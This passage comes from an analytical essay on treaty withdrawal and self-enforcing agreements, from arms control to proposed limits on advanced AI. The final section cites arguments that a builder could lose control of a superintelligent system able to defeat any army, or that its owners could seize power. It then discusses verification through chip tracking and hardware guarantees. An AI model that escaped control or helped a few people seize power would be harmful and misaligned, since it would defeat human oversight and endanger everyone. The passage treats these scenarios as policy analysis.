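Many of these exits were routine. For example, a state that ratifies a revised labor convention may automatically leave the old one. The count also omits threats to leave, which can be effective. The United States once gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on airline liability, obtained the changes it wanted and withdrew the notice before it took effect.

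Helfer argues that exit can help cooperation as well as damage it. A state that withdraws openly faces scrutiny that a secret violator avoids. Exit also removes members that would otherwise break the rules habitually. States have little reason to leave a treaty that requires little of them, so the low rate of exit does not prove that leaving harms the states that do it.

### Which countries react

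*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) finds that when a state leaves a multilateral treaty, only the treaty's other members react. Treaty exits are public, so if they damaged a state's general reputation, every government should become warier of it. Schmidt studied 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty on its own. For each case, he counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other countries joined each year. He compared members of the abandoned treaty with non-members that had previously cooperated and traded with the departing state to a similar degree.

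In the seven years beginning with the exit, members joined 7.9 percent fewer of these treaties relative to non-members. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. Non-members' behavior did not change. Members had not begun joining fewer treaties in the two years before the exit, which counts against the idea that relations were already deteriorating.

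Schmidt argues that governments learn from direct experience. When a country leaves a treaty, the remaining members are harmed by a broken commitment, while other governments only hear about it. The members' cooperation with the departing country falls more when that country is a major power or the treaty has many members. After exits from economic and security treaties, members also cooperate less with the departing country on human rights and the environment. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties have a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation.

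An exit can cause resentment even when it is announced and expected, as France's withdrawal from a NATO treaty on allied forces did in 1966. President Johnson ordered American officials to avoid recriminations. But when de Gaulle said American troops must leave France, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether that included the dead in military cemeteries. NATO members joined fewer treaties with France until de Gaulle died in 1970, and cooperation had recovered by 1972. Western-aligned countries outside NATO said little, and the Soviet ambassador offered France an alliance or a non-aggression treaty.

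A loss of 7.9 percent is modest, and the measure gives a minor technical convention the same weight as a major treaty. A quarrel could also have caused both the exit and the worse relations with members. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the average is weak evidence about the consequences of leaving an arms control agreement. If Schmidt is right about direct experience, a state can leave a small treaty without alarming non-members, but it offends almost every other state by leaving a nearly universal one.

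Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) find that withdrawals generally do not end international organizations, although the loss of founding members can hasten their end. In a later paper, Schmidt argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty concerned but damages relations, which hinders reform elsewhere.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which helped in 1993 but not in 2003. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors had found signs that it was hiding plutonium. The United States used the time to negotiate, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003, having expelled the inspectors, North Korea announced that it had to give only one more day's notice. Many governments disputed this, but the treaty's members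 never settled the question.

A full three months' notice would probably have made little difference in 2003, because the Security Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The United States had also accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. If the accusation was correct, North Korea had already gained from a hidden breach, and no notice period could have reversed that gain.

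### Kyoto, Paris and the climate convention

In December 2011, Canada gave notice that it would withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol. It left a year later, about two weeks before the end of the protocol's first five-year period. It had promised to keep its emissions 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they were far above that. The government said staying would cost about C$14 billion in emission credits. By leaving, Canada also avoided a rule that would have required it to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period.

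The other members had a year to respond after Canada gave notice, but they had little to threaten it with. A notice period removes the gain from leaving by surprise, but Canada gained from free riding, which didn't depend on surprise.

The first American exit from the Paris Agreement shows how a waiting period can delay and shorten a withdrawal. President Trump announced the exit in June 2017, but no member could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election, and the United States was out for only 107 days. Huikuri and Shim (2024) conclude in *Never Let Me Go* that the exit clause essentially muted the withdrawal's impact. That is truer of membership than of policy, since the administration had already abandoned the American emissions target in 2017.

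The waiting period had expired by Trump's second term, so the second US exit from the Paris Agreement took only a year, from January 2025 to January 2026. That month he announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention, which requires a year's notice. A country that leaves the convention automatically leaves the Paris Agreement too. It must belong to the convention before it can rejoin the agreement, so a later president would need to reverse both exits.

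As with Canada, notice gave other governments time but little leverage. They could still decide whether to withdraw along with the United States. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow*, Arias considers a wave of withdrawals unlikely because public support for global agreements remains largely intact.

### The landmine ban

Exits from the landmine ban did come in a wave. In the spring of 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Their exits took effect between late December and February 2026. Notice prevented a surprise, as the theory predicts, but Russia, being outside the treaty, had no cooperation to withdraw. The notice period mainly delayed the five countries' defensive preparations by six months. According to Mail.ru (2026), Prime Minister Donald Tusk said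 that Poland could mine its eastern border within 48 hours once it was out of the treaty.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war, so it declared that it was suspending the treaty. According to the Syrian news agency SANA (2026), the Landmine Monitor, a yearly report by campaigners, finds that Ukraine has produced and used mines while still bound by the treaty. This fits Helfer's warning that states may violate a treaty that is too hard to leave. The wartime restriction may also have given the other five a reason to leave while they were still at peace.

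Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals can hardly explain that figure, since none took effect before the last days of the year. Not every threatened country has rejected the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Lebanon joined in May 2026, during an armed conflict.

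### Investment treaties

A year's notice of withdrawal gives little protection to a foreign company that has built a power station, because the company cannot move the plant. Many investment treaties therefore protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a government withdraws. Huikuri and Shim examined the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties. Some let a government leave at any time, while others bind it for five years to several decades. The strictest allow exit only during a set window, and a government that misses it is bound for another term.

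Democracies that export capital tend to demand longer commitments in investment treaties with less democratic partners, whose promises to investors are harder to trust. They accept shorter commitments from other democracies because the same clause also binds the capital exporter. Governments unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties between 1995 and 2021. India ended 75 of them, Ecuador 25 and Indonesia 21.

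The surviving duties have the effect the theory expects of a long notice period, because a government cannot escape its promises to existing investors simply by leaving. But they depend on external enforcement, since investors can take a government to arbitration and ask national courts to collect the award. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, but in 2022 arbitrators ordered it to pay the British oil company Rockhopper about €190 million under that treaty for refusing permission to develop an offshore field. A review committee annulled the award in 2025 because of a problem with one of the arbitrators, not because Italy had left.

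## The end of the American-Russian arms control treaties since 2002

Unlike foreign investors, the United States and Russia had no arbitrator when they accused each other of breaking an arms control treaty, and each could respond only with its own weapons. Even so, agreements limited their nuclear forces for most of the half-century after 1972. Between 2002 and 2026, the main treaties between them expired, or one or both countries withdrew from them.

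| Treaty | Main terms | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | One missile defence site each, with up to 100 interceptors | 6 months | US left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 6 months | US left in August 2019 |
| Open Skies, 1992 | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | 6 months | US left in November 2020, Russia in December 2021 |
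| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 3 months | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

### Why these treaties could enforce themselves

Apart from Open Skies, these treaties in practice depended on two large countries. Neither could free ride on the restraint of others, and neither needed allies to punish a violation. The threat of punishment was also credible, because a country that sees its rival building missiles usually wants more of its own anyway, whereas a retaliatory tariff hurts the country that imposes it. Small-scale cheating gained little, since 50 hidden warheads hardly matter against an opponent with 1,500.

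Large-scale cheating was hard to hide because missile silos take years to build and each side had promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. (In 2021, independent researchers found about 300 new silos in China using commercial satellite images.) If the other side can respond before a new silo holds a missile, the cheater never gets the one-year payoff of 5 in the two-state game, and its payoff falls from 3 to 1.

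Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so New START added inspections. Each side could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile after they arrived and counted its warheads. If a country had secretly overloaded a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one of them, and twenty checks over two years would have about an 88 percent chance.

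### Missile defence

The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles. The reasoning was that a country would build more missiles if its existing ones might not get through, so restricting defences made it possible to limit the missiles themselves.

President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. He said the treaty kept the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea, and he did not accuse Russia of a breach. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia renounced START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never taken effect. The two presidents had, however, just signed another treaty to cut their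 countries' deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by 2012.

Countries outside the treaty had changed the value of the limits for the United States. Domestic politics also favoured withdrawal, since Republicans had wanted a national missile defence for years and Congress had made it official policy in 1999. Russia could not afford a build-up that would have made Bush reconsider.

Russia's response to the American exit from the ABM Treaty may simply have come late. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the exit. With a yearly discount factor (δ) of 0.9, a loss that arrives after 16 years counts for less than a fifth of what it would count for immediately. Bush had also been out of office for nine years by then. The United States had installed 44 interceptors, fewer than the treaty allowed at a single site,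 though they were meant to protect the whole country.

### The disputed cruise missile

Under the INF Treaty, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Inspections ended ten years later, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said that the tests had begun in the late 2000s, and that Russia flew the missile well over 500 km from a fixed test launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each kind of test could look lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

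Russia denied this and put the missile's range at 480 km. It displayed the launcher in January 2019, but the display could not establish the missile's range. Among other accusations against the United States, Russia argued that the launcher at the American missile defence base in Romania could fire cruise missiles from land, since the same launcher fires them from ships.

In February 2019 the United States suspended the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended it too. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the type of launcher that Russia had complained about. It first sent a launcher for such missiles abroad in 2024, to the Philippines. Russia had said it would not deploy missiles of this range before the United States did, but it dropped that promise in August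 2025. Later that year, Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 km, which, if true, means that Russia had understated the missile's range.

Slow detection and a slow response both weakened this treaty. In the two-state game, a state gains from a breach that goes unanswered for ten years unless δ is at least 0.93. Russia had less time to benefit, because it probably did not deploy the missile until about 2017. But President Donald Trump also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built most of its missile force in the forbidden range. The United States might therefore not have stayed in the treaty for long even if Russia had complied.

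### Observation flights

The Open Skies Treaty let its 34 members fly over one another's territory at short notice with cameras, and they shared the pictures. It did not limit weapons. In May 2020 the Trump administration gave notice that the United States would withdraw, citing Russian restrictions on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions. Russia replied that the Kaliningrad limit protected civilian air traffic, and that the United States restricted flights over Hawaii and Alaska. American allies also objected to the Russian restrictions but wanted to keep the treaty.

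The Open Skies flights were worth less to the United States than to its allies because it had better satellites. Domestic politics also mattered. The administration gave notice of withdrawal without the 120 days' warning that Congress had required. After the United States left, Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share their pictures with Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. Because the treaty had more than two parties, the American exit left it in force but less valuable to Russia, which could no longer photograph the United States while American allies could still photograph Russia.

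### New START from inspection to expiry

Inspections under New START ended long before the treaty's limits did. Both sides stopped them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from working. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said that Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine. The Kremlin still promised to respect the limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in return.

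Russia had thus linked an agreement that served both sides to a war in which they were opponents. As discussed earlier, such linkage can destroy an agreement that would otherwise hold. In this case, verification ended but the restraint continued.

New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so both knew when the treaty would end. In the simplest models of sovereign debt, a known end date rules out lending. Yet neither country rushed to build more weapons before the treaty expired in February 2026. Their rivalry would continue after that date, and each could still respond to a build-up by the other.

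In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). In January 2026 Trump told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires." On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty."

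Axios reported that day that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for at least six months, but American officials did not confirm the report. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the two sides agreed on the need for talks, but he found an informal extension hard to imagine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). On 11 February Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would keep to the limits only as long as the United States did, and that he had reason to expect Washington would. Each side can follow such a rule without signing anything, provided it can tell what the other is doing.

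### Whether the old limits still hold

The two countries last exchanged figures in September 2022. The United States declared 1,420 deployed warheads and Russia 1,549, against a limit of 1,550. The United States declared 659 deployed missiles and bombers and Russia 540, against a limit of 700.

American officials have since expressed some doubt about whether Russia stayed within the warhead limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government's compliance report for 2024 put Russia close to the limit for much of the year and possibly slightly above it at times, but did not describe a large breach.

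SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, estimates that Russia has 1,796 deployed warheads and America about 1,770. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they include weapons stored at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* that about 1,370 American warheads are on missiles. Adding one warhead for each of the 43 bombers from the 2022 exchange gives roughly 1,410, about 140 below the limit.

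It is less clear whether Russia is within the old limit. SIPRI figures reported in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Nga mở rộng kho vũ khí hạt nhân* imply about 892 warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines. The total of 1,596, before counting any bombers, would be slightly over the limit. However, analysts have to guess how many warheads each missile carries, and the likely error is larger than the excess. Some estimates assume that Russia's largest missiles carry only five each so that the total stays near the limit. These figures therefore cannot prove a small breach or rule one out. Inspections used to reduce this uncertainty.

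In a large breach, Russia could load stored warheads onto its existing bombers and missiles and raise its deployed arsenal by up to 60 percent. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators that Russia could pull ahead if the United States began a race to load more warheads. That prospect gives Washington a reason for restraint even without a treaty, at least towards Russia.

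### What China changes

China has never accepted a limit on its arsenal. According to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, up from about 620 at the start of 2026. SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025, so it would have to build them several times faster to reach 1,000 by then. Nearly all of China's warheads are in storage, but the United States has begun to plan for two large nuclear opponents at once.

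The two-state game shows how an outsider can undermine a treaty that both members are keeping. Suppose that staying within the limits costs the United States c a year, because it cannot respond to China. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 − c instead of 3, and the condition becomes

3 − c ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ (2 + c)/4.

This gives the original threshold of 1/2 when c is 0 and a threshold of 3/4 when c is 1. Once c reaches 2, the United States does at least as well in an unrestricted race as under the treaty, so it will not stay however patient it is. Russia has complied in this example, so complying more carefully would not repair the agreement. It could keep the United States in the treaty only by making the race worse for the United States.

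Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, called a treaty with only one nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026." He also objected that New START left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.

Adding China to the treaty would not automatically solve the problem. Albertson (2026), in *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires*, points out that equal limits would allow China to build up to the American level, while asking it to stop now would require a concession that Washington has not named. Three-way parity would also be impossible if the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China together and Russia wanted as many as the United States, because both demands could be met only if China had none.

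China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said in February that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage." He argued that the two largest nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first and urged Washington to respond positively to Putin's offer. Russia's condition for a wider treaty is that it also cover Britain and France.

### Response to breach or loss of a working restraint

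Defenders of the American exits argue that a treaty that only one side obeys is worse than no treaty. The argument is strongest for the INF Treaty, where years of complaints had not changed Russia's conduct. It cannot justify leaving the ABM Treaty, since Bush alleged no breach. Critics reply that leaving the INF Treaty punished Russia only if the United States then deployed missiles that Russia feared. Until it did, Russia could openly deploy missiles it had previously had to deny.

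Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, defends Trump's decision not to extend New START and quotes officials who made the same case. They argue that because Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, a renewal would have bound only the United States. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) criticizes Trump for letting the last binding limits expire with no negotiations under way and no coherent plan for new limits.

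Russia plainly broke its duty to admit inspectors and share data, but on the American government's own evidence it roughly kept to the treaty's numerical limits. Putin's offer covered only those limits, and the United States could have accepted it without removing any warheads. It could also have abandoned the pledge as soon as Russia exceeded the limits, if it found out in time. The main drawbacks would have been a delay in loading more warheads to deter China and a precedent that a country can drop inspections and still get the limits it wants. The delay would matter only if the United States needs more than 1,550 deployed warheads, and American experts disagree about that.

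Russia disputes the American motive. Its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said in July that Washington let the limits lapse to stay free to add warheads, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. DiNanno had indeed said that the president could order the use of stored weapons. But by American estimates, the United States has not yet deployed more than the treaty allowed.

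Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, proposes building the next treaty around inspections and shared information instead of numerical limits. As a first step, he had suggested keeping a few parts of the old system, including data exchanges twice a year and a promise not to interfere with satellites. Such measures would shorten the detection lag without requiring either side to decide how many weapons it needs against China. They would do less to restrain a government that already wants to build more weapons.

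### Talks in late 2026

Trump raised a three-way cap on warheads with President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May and reported "a very positive response," according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Days later, Xi and Putin jointly criticized Washington for failing to work on a replacement for New START. The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans* (2026) reports that they also condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system. Russia was thus again making the argument behind the ABM Treaty, and China had joined it.

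The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi also proposed a system for communicating in a crisis, but that China still wants the other two to cut their arsenals first. The next day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told Interfax that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

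Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests a pledge that would need no inspectors. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents would each promise to stay at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers as long as the other two did. Lewis estimates that China has about 492, or 642 if it fills all its silos, so no country would have to dismantle anything. This makes the agreement shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, and therefore easy to keep. It would begin to constrain China once it had filled its silos and added another 58 launchers, and satellites could detect most breaches before the new launchers were ready. The pledge would not limit warheads, so all three countries could still put more on their existing missiles.

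## Agreements between states that build advanced AI

An agreement to limit advanced AI would be harder to monitor than the nuclear treaties, because satellites can count missile launchers but cannot show what the chips in a data center are computing. A government might also gain more by breaking it. The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, have not agreed to limit what those companies build, though they have agreed to talk, to warn each other about dangerous incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military decisions.

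### What governments and companies have promised

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence," Trump's name for AI. Neither defines "incident." In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share with each other.

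Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI needs "minimum guardrails," but Trump said they "didn't get into the definition," according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

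The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. China's foreign ministry reported only that AI should stay under human control and mentioned no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower rule, that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

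Neither president wants a machine to start a war, so this is an easy promise to make, but commanders may find it harder to keep. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. An officer who approves every recommendation within a second might satisfy the wording, and a foreign government could not easily detect this.

The White House accord of 29 September is an agreement between Trump and six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company should control the risks of its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and give a committee of its board oversight of the whole system (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding. On 3 December the companies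 agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force, but its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*, 2026), which gives it little reason to slow the companies down.

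Some companies have also made conditional promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this pledge with a new policy. Semafor reported that under this policy Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. If every company followed that rule, at most one would be far enough ahead to pause, and in a close race none would. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and called for the industry and governments to coordinate the pace of development. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI.

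Nobody can compel either government to keep its promises to the other, or the companies to honor the accord. The evaluators could expose a broken promise if their contracts let them publish what they find, but they could not stop a company from training a model. A California law in force since January 2026 does let the state seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large developer that violates its own published safety framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

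### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states could keep a much more demanding agreement with little enforcement. The agreement would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far better than people at nearly every mental task. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the main premise of those who want America to race for ASI, that the first state to build it would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even nuclear deterrence.

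If that is true, they reply, China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project's data centers and chip plants before it succeeded. The builder could also lose control of a system that, by assumption, can defeat any army. Losing control is more likely if capabilities improve very quickly, as they must for one state to get so far ahead. Even if the builder kept control, the few people in charge of the system could seize power at home. Better secrecy would not remove the danger, because rivals who could no longer keep pace by stealing the research would have more reason to attack.

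Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their example gives a state these payoffs:

| | The other state holds back | The other state builds ASI |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It builds ASI | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p). A state does better to hold back if

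10p ≥ 1 + p, which simplifies to p ≥ 1/9.

Cooperating is a state's better choice if it is at least about 11 percent confident that its rival will cooperate too, so Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, no amount of confidence would make cooperating the better choice.

The conclusion depends on the payoff of 2 for building alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need 50 percent confidence, and if it were more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples also requires much more trust. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of an ASI that it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent confident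 that China would do the same.

Advocates of racing value winning highly. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects ASI to give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else. In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority," and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Bessent still calls an American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Someone who expects the winner to keep control and use its power well can reasonably value winning above mutual restraint.

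The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely the winner is to lose control or provoke a war, and two governments may disagree about this too. If one sees a prisoner's dilemma and the other a trust dilemma, the one that sees a prisoner's dilemma will build and the other will follow. Katzke and Futerman assume informed, rational governments that put survival first. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good," though he adds that "we have to watch it." A president who believes this may not see the dangers that make the race a trust dilemma.

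Katzke and Futerman's argument still relies partly on fear of punishment. They think the prospect of conflict with a rival "may be enforcement enough," so a state holds back partly because it expects an attack if it builds advanced AI.

### How long a breach could stay hidden

Even if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, states that deal with each other repeatedly might keep to a limit. Suppose the two states receive the payoffs of the earlier game (3 for complying, 1 after a breakdown, 5 for cheating alone) every month. Both have a monthly δ of 0.95, as would a government that discounts the future by 1 percent a month and sees a 4 percent chance each month that a technical advance will make the agreement obsolete.

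The detection-lag formula implies that the agreement can survive a lag of up to 13 months, because 0.95¹³ is still just above 1/2. The table shows how this limit changes with the cheater's payoffs.

| Cheater's monthly payoff while the breach is hidden | Monthly payoff afterwards | Longest detection lag at which cheating does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 13 months |
| 9 | 1 | 5 months |
| 5 | 2, because it keeps part of its lead | 7 months |
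| 5 | 5, because the other state can no longer respond | None |

In the last case, cheating brings 5 forever and complying brings 3, so no discount factor is high enough to make complying worthwhile. This case represents the decisive advantage that Katzke and Futerman concede to their opponents. If they are right, the threat of punishment after the fact cannot deter cheating. For an agreement to hold, states would have to fear ASI itself or be able to stop a secret project before it succeeds.

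### Slower development instead of a halt

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their work on hardware-enabled guarantees, argue that an agreement on how to build AI can be more stable than a halt to development if states can verify it. A state that cheats on a halt pulls ahead by all the progress it makes, because the others have stopped. If the others are still developing AI under agreed safety rules, the cheating state gains only the difference between its pace and theirs.

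Suppose a project makes a month's progress every month if it ignores the safety rules and 0.6 of a month's if it follows them. After ten months of hidden cheating, a project would be ten months ahead under a halt and four months ahead under the safety rules. If the lead under a halt is worth 9 a month and the lead under the safety rules is worth 5, a halt can survive a detection lag of up to 5 months and the safety rules a lag of up to 13, so only the safety rules would survive a lag of ten months.

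But the two agreements may not have the same lag. During a halt, any large training run is a breach, so inspectors only have to find it. Safety rules allow thousands of chips to run in known data centers, and inspectors must work out which are being used to break the rules. If this raised the lag to 14 months, safety rules would lose their advantage over a halt with a 5-month lag. Continued development also brings every state closer to a system that might end its rivals' ability to respond. The case for safety rules therefore depends more on good verification than the case for a halt does.

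### Ways to check compliance

Katzke and Futerman propose several overlapping verification methods, so that one may detect a project that another misses. Aarne and Petrie add detailed checks on the chip supply.

| Method | What it could reveal | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence services | Large data centers, their power supply and unusual construction | Major powers already have these |
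| Tracking chips from factory to data center | Missing chips and unregistered computing power | Export licenses cover some chips, but there is no international registry |
| Whistleblowers, auditors and inspectors | How a developer trains and tests its models | American companies have promised to hire auditors, but neither country admits the other's inspectors |
| Security processors attached to AI chips | Whether a computation followed agreed rules | Some components exist, but no design that rival states trust |

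The security processors, which Aarne and Petrie call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would let a chip's owner prove how it has used the chip, and could block computations that break the rules. Existing open-source security projects offer a starting point, but Aarne and Petrie think commercial designs would often be too weak for rival states to rely on. A government might also fear that the designer had hidden a weakness in the processors. Observers have speculated that the US National Security Agency hid weaknesses in two encryption standards.

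Rivals could design the processor together and make each other justify every choice. They could instead fit each device with two processors, one from each side, and lock the device if the processors' outputs differ. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost. Each side could also build the protective casing for the other's chips.

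Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The chance would be 95 percent with 3,000 tampered devices and 1 percent with ten. Sampling would therefore protect better against secret large-scale training, which takes many chips, than against theft, because one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model out of a monitored data center. States would also have to account for the powerful chips already in use without security processors.

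Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that arms control agreements are rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman expect less difficulty with ASI, since a project to build it would need enormous data centers that states could keep separate from military computers. They concede that control would be harder if training were spread over many sites or became more efficient. Their distinction between an ASI project and civilian AI is also doubtful, because the companies that sell AI to the public are trying to build far more capable systems.

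### A draft treaty with strong enforcement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. If credible evidence showed that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions." They would normally try measures such as sanctions first, but as a last resort they could sabotage or bomb data centers, including those of countries outside the agreement.

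Under MIRI's draft, a member could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Arms control treaties use similar language, but a country that leaves one is free to build the weapons. MIRI's draft would require the departing country to spend the notice period helping inspectors certify that it would be unable to build prohibited systems afterwards. This would keep countries from leaving to build those systems, but it would also make leaving nearly pointless, which could lead some governments to refuse to sign and others to cheat, as Helfer warned.

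The threat of force is also much more believable against a small country than against a nuclear power. An American president would have to risk war with China to destroy a Chinese data center, and might prefer to negotiate new limits. Farrell and Maskin identified this problem with punishments that hurt the punisher. Even MIRI's agreement would have to be largely self-enforcing between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

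### Comparisons with debt and arms control

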